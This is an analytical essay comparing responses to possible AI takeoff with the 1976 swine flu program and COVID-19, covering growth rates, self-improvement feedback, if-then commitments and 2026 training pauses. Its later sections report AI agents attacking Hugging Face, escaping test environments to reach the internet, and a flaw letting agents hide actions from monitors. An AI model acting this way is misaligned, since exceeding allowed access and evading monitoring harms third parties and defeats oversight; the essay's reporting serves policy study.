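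The claim has more support now than it had in February, including Anthropic's figure for how much of its research AI does. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the researcher Lilian Weng left a company she co-founded to lead work on self-improving AI at OpenAI, and the start-up Recursive Superintelligence raised hundreds of millions of dollars. The investment shows that informed people expect the self-improvement loop to close, but not that it has closed, just as Kilbourne's confidence in 1976 was not evidence that the virus was spreading.

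Even if both of Shumer's claims are right, February 2020 fits his claim about takeoff better than his claim about jobs. A takeoff inside a few companies could look unremarkable from outside and then quickly become obvious. Jobs change as employers buy software, reorganize and settle questions of liability, which rarely happens within three weeks.

### Two replies to Shumer

In *AI Is Not Covid*, John Coogan, who co-hosts a technology talk show, answered that COVID-19 cases followed a logistic curve, which starts out like exponential growth and then levels off. A virus runs out of people to infect, while AI can keep growing as long as it can get more energy. Coogan nevertheless expects people to experience AI as a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and "time to adjust". He also expects AI to affect people unevenly, whereas anyone could catch the virus. For example, he expects patients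 to still want a surgeon to operate on them.

The levelling off is a weak reason to reject the comparison. Most people in England had not been infected by the end of 2020, so a shortage of people left to infect did little to protect anyone that March. If AI has more room to grow than a virus, that makes waiting more dangerous. Coogan's reassurance rests mainly on the bottlenecks. They are a strong reply to the claim about jobs, which depends on how quickly hospitals, schools and firms adopt AI. They are a weaker reply to the claim about AI research, where the work is mostly software and the companies building the tools are also their keenest users. A shortage of computing hardware could still slow that research.

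In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who both work with the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, reject the comparison because AI is useful. They write that AI is not "a storm or an epidemic" to wait out. One of their examples is a father who used a chatbot to research his son's illness and find experts who could help. They worry that frightening comparisons push legislators to restrict AI, and they propose tax credits for training workers and laws that protect people's right to use computing tools.

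They misread Shumer, who advises people to spend an hour a day using AI, not to hide from it. But they are right that slowing a virus deprives nobody of anything good, whereas slowing AI may delay medicines and cheaper services. In the threshold *C*/(*C* + *H*), these lost benefits add to *C*, which raises the probability of harm needed to justify acting. The size of the increase depends on the measure. A ban on chatbots would give up the benefits they describe, while requiring a few companies to report how much of their research AI does would give up almost none.

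### The missing example of 1976

No prominent argument against early measures on AI seems to rest on the 1976 program. This is surprising, because the program fits such an argument well. Respected experts pointed to a frightening precedent, the government acted, and the vaccine injured people. Opponents of early action usually cite failed predictions instead.

*Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) begins with two predictions of catastrophe. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century, and in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast mass famine. Bailey concludes that people are terrible at predicting the future, especially the apocalypse.

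Bailey's argument depends on how often such warnings prove false, and that number is hard to interpret. Russell gave humanity a 25% chance of survival, and things with a 25% chance often happen. The record of extinction warnings also can't include one that came true, because nobody would be left to write it down. To show that early action is unwise, Bailey would need cases in which people acted on a warning and the action did more harm than good, not just failed predictions. The swine flu program is such a case, but it would support him only in part, because the harm came from giving people the vaccine, not from making it.

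Another common example is the "Y2K bug", a fault that threatened to make computers misread dates after 1999. Programmers spent years correcting it, and the year 2000 arrived without disaster. Many people now remember the fear as a panic, but a calm outcome after a large repair effort cannot show that there was never a danger. Some countries that did much less also had few failures, so part of the spending was probably unnecessary.

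Defenders of caution sometimes compare AI to a drug whose fatal dose is unknown. Someone warns against each increase, and the warnings look more foolish after each safe dose, until one dose kills. The comparison is fair, but it can suggest that safe doses provide no evidence about the danger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of ten increasing doses is fatal, with each dose equally likely to be the one. Before any dose is taken, the chance that the first is fatal is 5%. After five safe doses, the chance that a fatal dose exists has fallen to 33%, but the chance that the next dose is fatal has risen to 6.7%. Past false alarms can therefore justify doubting the danger in general without justifying less caution about the next step. The same would hold for AI only if each new generation of systems resembled a larger dose, which is disputed.

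Mindplex's *The Big One* uses the 2009 swine flu to argue for preparation, warning against assuming that the next warning will be false because earlier ones were. Writers on AI and pandemics usually come no closer than this to discussing the 1976 program.

### GPT-2, 2019

Some warnings about AI may also have been false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several plausible paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse, so it published only a small version, about a twelfth the size of the full model. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months.

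OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. By November, two computer science graduates had published a copy of similar size, so withholding the full model no longer kept a model of that size from the public.

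This was probably a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, but an early warning about the technology. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert propaganda campaigns, several linked to states, had used its newer models, though the campaigns seemed to have reached few people.

The response also had much milder consequences than the one in 1976. Some researchers waited nine months for the full model, and people ridiculed OpenAI for supposedly calling a text generator too dangerous to release. But the company had staged its response, much as Alexander wanted to in 1976. A developer can release a withheld model at any time, just as a government can use a stored vaccine later, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The option to hold back and act later does apply to AI as it did to swine flu, and it favours holding back first when there is little evidence.

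### The open letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Krakovna had co-founded, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They feared widespread propaganda, job losses and, eventually, the loss of human control. They wanted developers to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop.

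No major developer announced a pause in response, and Musk launched his own AI company that July. The partial pauses of 2026 came three years later and for other reasons. The letter's signatories had argued that developers should not go further until they could show that the risks were manageable. They had not predicted a disaster within six months or by any other date. Some critics count the letter as a false alarm because more powerful systems followed without a catastrophe, but later events cannot refute a demand of this kind.

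Hardly anyone acted on the letter calling for a six-month pause, so it was not a premature response and provides no evidence about what harm a pause would do. A pause of that length might not have been very noticeable, since GPT-4 stayed at or near the top of public rankings until March 2024. Its value would have depended on whether the companies and governments used the time, and the response to COVID-19 in February 2020 is a reason to doubt that they would have used it without a plan.

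An early pause might also affect the next one. In the discussion of *ai pause the case for asap*, participants disagreed about whether doing something once makes it easier to do again, with COVID-19 as a possible counterexample. One participant doubted that the world was less prepared for a pandemic than in 2020 and expected people to take the next severe one more seriously at the start. In the United States, memories of the 1976 swine flu program helped stall a modest flu program two years later, but they did not stop the government from preparing vaccine for everyone in 2009.

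## AI progress and an epidemic compared by growth, lag and response time

Researchers have measured the speed of both AI progress and COVID-19, but most comparisons between them rest on impressions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in its January update *Time Horizon 1.1* that the best models' time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gives a doubling time of roughly four months. Anthropic was describing METR's measurements, so the two figures are not independent.

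If an epidemic doubles every three days, a week's delay in responding lets it grow about fivefold. Any quantity growing exponentially takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, doublings to grow fivefold, so the equivalent delay for AI is about 2.3 times the doubling time of the AI measure being compared.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Delay that allows fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in Europe before government measures | 3 days | 1 week |
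| Time horizon since 2024 (METR) | 89 days | 7 months |
| Time horizon (Anthropic) | About 4 months | 9 months |
| Time horizon since 2023 (METR) | 131 days | 10 months |
| Time horizon since 2019 (METR) | 196 days | 15 months |

On the two fastest AI estimates, the doubling time for AI progress is 30 to 40 times longer than it was for the early epidemic. A government that delayed its response through February 2020 could have let the epidemic double nearly ten times, while a month's delay in responding to AI allows about a quarter or a third of a doubling.

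The 89-day figure is the least certain in the table. METR gives no margin of error for it, and METR's previous set of test tasks gave 109 days for mostly the same models. Estimates for individual models are also uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, which spans about two doublings, or six to eight months of progress. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the other 26 would take.

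The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth since 2024 may come from the scale's unevenness, which is a reason to prefer the four-month figure.

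By spring 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what METR's test could measure, and METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. In November METR published a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

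### Capability is not harm

Five times as many infections mean about five times as many deaths, at least until hospitals fill up. Harm from AI does not necessarily rise in proportion to a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, because most of the extra ability may go into harmless work.

Harm from AI may instead begin when capability crosses a threshold. Suppose that a dangerous project becomes possible once a model can do work that takes a skilled person 160 hours (an invented threshold), and that the best model today can manage 16. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, which is about thirteen months if each takes four months and just under ten if each takes 89 days. At either rate, a safeguard started now would be ready in time if it takes nine months to build and late if it takes eighteen. If work on the nine-month safeguard starts three months late, it would still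 be ready in time at the slower rate, but at the faster rate it would be about two months late, which may be too late to prevent the harm.

The estimates of deaths per week of delay in 2020 have no counterpart for AI. The effect of a delay in responding to AI depends on how many doublings remain before a threshold, and nobody knows how many thresholds there are or where they are.

A lockdown that brings R below 1 makes infections fall, so a government that acts late can partly make up for the delay by keeping the lockdown longer. Halting AI development, by contrast, stops capability from growing but does not reduce it, and people can keep using existing models.

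Test results may also overstate what AI does at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI. He finds that real research work is messier than the test tasks and that AI completes much shorter pieces of it. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal task horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. This is good evidence against reading a time horizon as a forecast of what AI will do at work, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which Naam says has not released comparable data.

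### Eighteen months for an audit

A law's requirements can take effect long after it is signed, as in Illinois. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary. Audits start on 1 January 2028, nearly 18 months after the signing, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

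The gap between the signature and the first audits is almost eighteen months. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would double about four and a half times in that period, growing about 22-fold. If it doubles every 89 days, it would double about six times and grow about 70-fold.

On 5 March 2020, SAGE told the British government to plan social measures, and the lockdown began eighteen days later, on 23 March. At a doubling time of three days, the epidemic doubled six times in between. Measured in doublings, Illinois is about as slow as Britain was, and its eighteen months exclude the time legislators spent drafting and debating the bill.

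The comparison is a little unfair to Illinois. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about one and a half doublings after it was signed. Developers must then disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Competent auditors without conflicts of interest may take time to find. Their audits will check whether developers comply with the law, but these checks would not by themselves slow a takeoff.

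Legislatures can act much faster when they are alarmed. In 1976 Congress approved the vaccine money about three weeks after Ford's announcement, and it passed the liability bill within days of the news about Legionnaires' disease. Three weeks is less than a fifth of a four-month doubling time. If lawmakers agreed that a takeoff had begun, they would probably have time to pass legislation, but it might not be good legislation.

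Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for regulation and a broader slowdown. But President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Companies can act without a law, and OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. However, OpenAI was responding to a visible break-in, and the pace of research may change without any such event.

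Detecting a change in AI progress takes less time than passing a law in response. METR began a review inside Anthropic on 12 August and published its report 85 days later, on 5 November, which is at most about one doubling for AI. In 2020, a new measure took nine days to show up in confirmed cases, which was three doublings for the epidemic. Relative to the rate of growth, outsiders with access to a developer's data can therefore see a change sooner than epidemiologists could in March 2020.

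### What Anthropic's own figures measure

The most quoted sign of a takeoff is Anthropic's claim that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figure comes from a six-level scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large chunks of work under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement. The 26% rating, from August 2026, was up from less than 1% in February, and Anthropic rated none of its work at level 5.

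A share that rises from 1% to 26% in six months doubles about every 39 days, but it cannot keep doubling because it cannot exceed 100%. Many tasks may also have been close to level 4 already, so a modest improvement in the model could have raised them to that level at the same time. The company rated its own work, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that it did so from internal records, including Slack messages.

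The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it advances. On speed, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Its engineers were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

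METR's autumn review is the best evidence so far on Anthropic's overall pace of AI progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, says that METR saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks faster than it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a best estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace on Anthropic's index of benchmark results (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty.

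A fourfold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be true. If AI makes two-thirds of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes half as long. If AI leaves half of the work unchanged, it can at most double the pace, however fast it is. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. In informal polls in October, employees reported speed-ups of up to twelve times, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

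Estimates of the speed-up have risen quickly. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the technical report for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, had put it at 1.5 times or more. The report for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher, partly because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In 1976, by contrast, each month without a new outbreak made a pandemic less likely.

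METR acknowledges serious weaknesses in its result. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR says the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor of 1.9, they would double every six or seven weeks on METR's trend, or about every two months on Anthropic's. A delay of only three and a half to five months would then allow fivefold growth.

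### Can the feedback sustain itself?

If the pace of progress doubles once and then stays there, AI has sped up AI research without starting a runaway process. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what it would take for progress to keep speeding up without more researchers or chips.

Their model follows a gain around a loop. Better algorithms let a developer build a more capable model with the same computing power. The more capable model contributes to research, and the extra research produces better algorithms. Each step has an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of three of them:

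(better algorithms from research) × (research effort from capability) × (capability from better algorithms)

The first term reflects that improvements may become harder to find. If the product is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one and the growth rate keeps rising. Below 1, successive gains shrink and the extra growth fades unless something else sustains it.

Like R, this product has a threshold at 1. But an epidemic with R steadily above 1 grows exponentially, whereas AI progress with the product above 1 would grow faster than exponentially. Below 1, an outbreak dies out, while AI progress continues as long as companies keep adding people and chips.

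Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8.

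The middle term is a rough estimate because there is almost no direct evidence for it. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. If the tools now make researchers four times as productive, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. This gives a loop strength of about 0.56, well below the threshold.

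That conclusion could easily change. The same paper lists a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold, which would roughly double the first term. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high. The table shows the loop strength under both assumptions.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | If AI doubles research productivity | If AI quadruples it |
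|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1, and other corrections would lower all four numbers. For example, people's work is only part of what research needs, so quadrupling their output does not quadruple research effort. Companies are also using much more computing power for AI that does research, so each unit of research effort may yield less than is assumed in the first term. The best guess is still that the loop was not self-sustaining in mid-2026, but changing one disputed input can reverse that conclusion.

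A feedback loop with a strength below 1 can also explain METR's finding. At a strength of 0.5, each gain produces another half as large, and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. In the simplest case, this loop would double the pace that people and chips could sustain alone, and the pace would then stop rising. A reported doubling in the speed of progress is therefore not enough to distinguish this case from the early part of a takeoff.

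Cunningham and colleagues expect the middle term to rise as models improve and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them wrote in a July research note for METR (2026) that shortages of data, computing power or experiments might cause an acceleration to fade, but that the evidence for any of these was not overwhelming. In its autumn review, METR found no major obstacle to continued progress over the following twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times.

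### The equivalent of spread beyond Fort Dix

In 1976 officials needed to know whether a virus that had spread in crowded barracks could keep spreading in the general population. The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research also comes from favourable conditions. Most of it describes one company, whose staff use AI constantly, and it is strongest for programming and other work that a computer can check.

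Cunningham and colleagues describe how such progress could stop. AI might rapidly improve one part of building models while people still had to improve the rest. For instance, if software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. They call the result a "growth spurt", which resembles an outbreak that runs out of recruits to infect.

Research judgement is the most important place to look for wider spread. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked models to suggest a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. But at 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of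 the time.

In another Anthropic experiment, a group of AI agents worked on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

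Newsroom America reports that in November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task close to its researchers' own work. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that the gains have not spread far beyond the work that suits AI best.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a criterion for recognizing the AI equivalent of wider spread. Each system must help build a successor that is better at improving AI, so that either a similar advance takes less work or the same resources produce a larger one. These gains must also continue from one system to the next, just as an outbreak lasts only if cases keep causing new ones.

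The nearest equivalent of a second outbreak would therefore be several successive models that each made the next comparable advance easier, after allowing for extra staff and chips. The evidence would be stronger if the gains extended to choosing what to research, and if outsiders found them at a second company. Neither a larger share of code written by AI nor a single burst of faster progress would be enough.

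Waiting for this evidence could allow a lot of growth before a response begins. If a new model appears every four months, watching three of them takes a year, which is three doublings at a four-month doubling time and about six if the pace has nearly doubled. A demanding test protects against false alarms, but like a trigger of several hundred flu cases, it gives the process longer to grow.

A lack of warning signs is also less reassuring with AI than it was with swine flu in 1976. Health officials around the world were looking for swine flu, so each month without a reported outbreak was evidence that it was not spreading. With AI, the first signs may appear in models that only their developer can use. thezvi observes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Mythos.

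### Where AI differs from an epidemic

Nobody can calculate how often a takeoff follows early signs like these, because there has never been one. Flu experts in 1976 had few precedents, but they knew that the last two antigenic shifts had each caused a pandemic. The closest historical evidence for AI suggests that a takeoff is less likely. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort, and past discoveries haven't boosted later research enough to sustain an acceleration. But none of those industries made a product that could do research, so their record is a poor guide to AI that can.

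Without a track record, *p*, the probability compared with the threshold *C*/(*C* + *H*), is a judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help. Clark knows more about the evidence than most people, but his company has a stake in the answer. Even a system that could build its successor might not start a takeoff, because each further improvement could take more work than the last.

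For AI, the cost of acting, *C*, includes the benefits that a slowdown would delay. A month's delay may sacrifice more as the models improve, but how much more depends on where the progress occurs. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely at first in narrow skills, such as programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy. Slowing that progress might sacrifice little outside those fields in the short run, although a narrow system could discover methods that make AI more widely useful.

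People's reactions to an epidemic tend to slow it, while their reactions to AI progress are likely to speed it up. In 2020, rising deaths made many people stay at home, which slowed the virus even without an order. News that AI is speeding up AI research is likely to attract investment, which buys more chips and speeds up the research further. Local opposition did lead to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, but those residents were objecting to having data centres nearby and had no particular reason to object more when research sped up.

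Unlike a virus, an AI developer can also respond to a policy before it takes effect, by hurrying to finish training a model or moving the work elsewhere. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that whoever continues in secret while others pause could take the lead. But governments can negotiate with developers, and developers can stop voluntarily. OpenAI has written that it would slow or stop development if continuing posed an unacceptable safety risk, though the company itself would judge what is acceptable.

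The companies also control most of the measurements. Cunningham and colleagues needed to know how much developers spend on running AI for their own research, but found no public data. They suggest that developers could publish this figure, along with the number of researchers and the share of technical advances that AI produces. The outside evidence is less varied than it looks, because METR produced the time horizons, employs two of the economics paper's authors and carried out the review at Anthropic.

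Anthropic has conflicting incentives when it reports its progress. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR visited, and faster progress could make the company look more valuable to investors but also more alarming to regulators. Anthropic said it had removed evidence from the report because the details might help other developers speed up. That is a sensible precaution if the acceleration is real, but it also prevents anyone else from checking whether it is. At Fort Dix, by contrast, laboratories outside the Army identified the virus.

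## Preparing for an AI slowdown without committing to one

In 1976 the government could have made a vaccine without committing to vaccinate anyone. The equivalent for AI is to acquire the means to slow or stop the training of new models before deciding whether to do so. Those means are less obvious than a vaccine was for swine flu.

In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend an exercise from public administration courses, which is to start from the last act a plan requires and work backward through everything that has to come first. If the last act is for several developers to stop a certain kind of training and for outsiders to confirm it, the outsiders need tools that can distinguish a data centre training a new model from one serving customers. This is hard because a model in reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, spends much of its time producing answers,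 just as it does for customers. Before that, somebody needs legal authority to order the stop, or the companies need permission to agree on one without breaking competition law. Before anyone gives the order, somebody has to measure how fast AI is advancing, using the developers' own data. The engineers also need to have rehearsed a stop, so that they know how long it takes and what goes wrong. A senior health official told Neustadt and Fineberg that one day spent imagining everything that could go wrong would have caught many of the swine flu program's troubles.

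On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking for this kind of preparation. It says that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The 1,224 signatories want the United States to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they do not call for a stop or a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also reads it as a request to prepare, though he would go somewhat further.

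The letter doesn't specify a trigger, a measure of progress or a date for a decision. That is reasonable in a text of a few sentences, but someone who would slow down tomorrow and someone who would wait for a disaster could both sign it. The advisers of March 1976 similarly agreed even though their private estimates of the risk ranged from 2% to 20%.

Some legal authority to restrict AI models already exists. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. But these restrictions applied to finished models, and a takeoff could happen inside a company that released nothing.

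### If-then commitments

Companies have been naming triggers in advance since 2023. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to have particular safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, modeled on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and the company promised to pause training if the models' abilities outran the safeguards. A year later, Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that people who disagree about whether a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and that the most expensive measures apply only in that case. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds of this kind.

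One of these commitments partly worked in August 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have crossed the threshold and immediately required closer monitoring whenever Astra used tools. On 1 September, it decided that Astra had crossed it. OpenAI had therefore taken a limited measure on weak evidence while it looked for better evidence, which is how a staged response should work.

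But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards. It announced in the same post that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

A company can also withdraw its promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the world might become less safe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem across the industry. Many leaders think a slowdown may be necessary, but each company would lose too much by slowing down alone. They might all prefer that everyone slowed down, yet each gains by continuing whatever the others do. A unilateral pledge is easy to make while its condition looks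 remote but becomes harder to keep as the condition approaches, so the company is most tempted to rewrite it just when it would matter.

The other weakness is that the "if" may describe the wrong event. OpenAI's first pause of 2026 began after a break-in that did not involve Astra, the first model it rated Critical. In August the company wrote that it needed to go beyond its existing framework.

### OpenAI stops twice

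After OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and restarted what it considered safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release. The company announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

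OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The two weeks are about a ninth of a doubling in the time horizon if it doubles every four months, or about a sixth if it doubles every 89 days.

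The largest run restarted once new safety and security requirements were in place. But OpenAI was still defining those requirements after the pause began, so nobody outside the company could have said in July what would end the pause.

Under the new rules, staff had 30 minutes after the most serious kind of monitoring alert to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

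On 20 September a model in a closed test environment found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. A rehearsal might have revealed the fault in the shutdown.

OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and its internal use of its most capable models. It gave the public two versions of its conditions for ending the pause. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes a promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but an outsider can't check whether a company is confident. The technical report that Kahn (2026) quotes in *OpenAI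 pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* was more precise. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses).

OpenAI ended its pause and restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the red-teaming, in which its agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their test environments and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed what the agents found and said they had not discovered an easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

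That seems to meet both conditions, but the evidence comes from OpenAI. METR and the research group Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

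OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can stop some of its most valuable work and start again within weeks. They are weaker evidence about responding to a takeoff, because in both cases the company had a visible break-in and a security problem that its own engineers could repair. If the problem were the speed of AI research itself, there would be no single fault to fix and no obvious moment to restart.

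### Anthropic's six weeks

The same summer, Anthropic's models also took unauthorized actions on the internet during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, and that OpenAI announced its pause days later. By 1 September it was known that Anthropic had paused some work too, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of it had resumed under new safeguards. Two well-informed companies had taken different public positions on similar events within days of each other, which suggests that the trigger for a slowdown may not be obvious.

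Anthropic then delayed its next model, though no incident had forced it to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that the company would not begin pretraining the model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge collection of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better *alignment*, the work of making AI behave as its developers intend.

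UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei admits they will make up for some of the lost time. The company will extend the delay if progress on security is unsatisfactory in January.

| | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November–January |
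|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The attack on Hugging Face, then signs that Astra might be a critical hacking risk | A model's escape from its test environment | A decision to require higher standards, with no incident |
| **Scope** | Some reinforcement learning; the largest run for longer | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
| **Cost** | Two weeks, delays to research and permanent monitoring | 11 days | At least six weeks, and staff moved to other work |
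| **Review point** | No date announced | No date announced | January |
| **Condition for restarting** | New security and safety requirements in place | Gap closed and further red-teaming done | Satisfactory progress on security |

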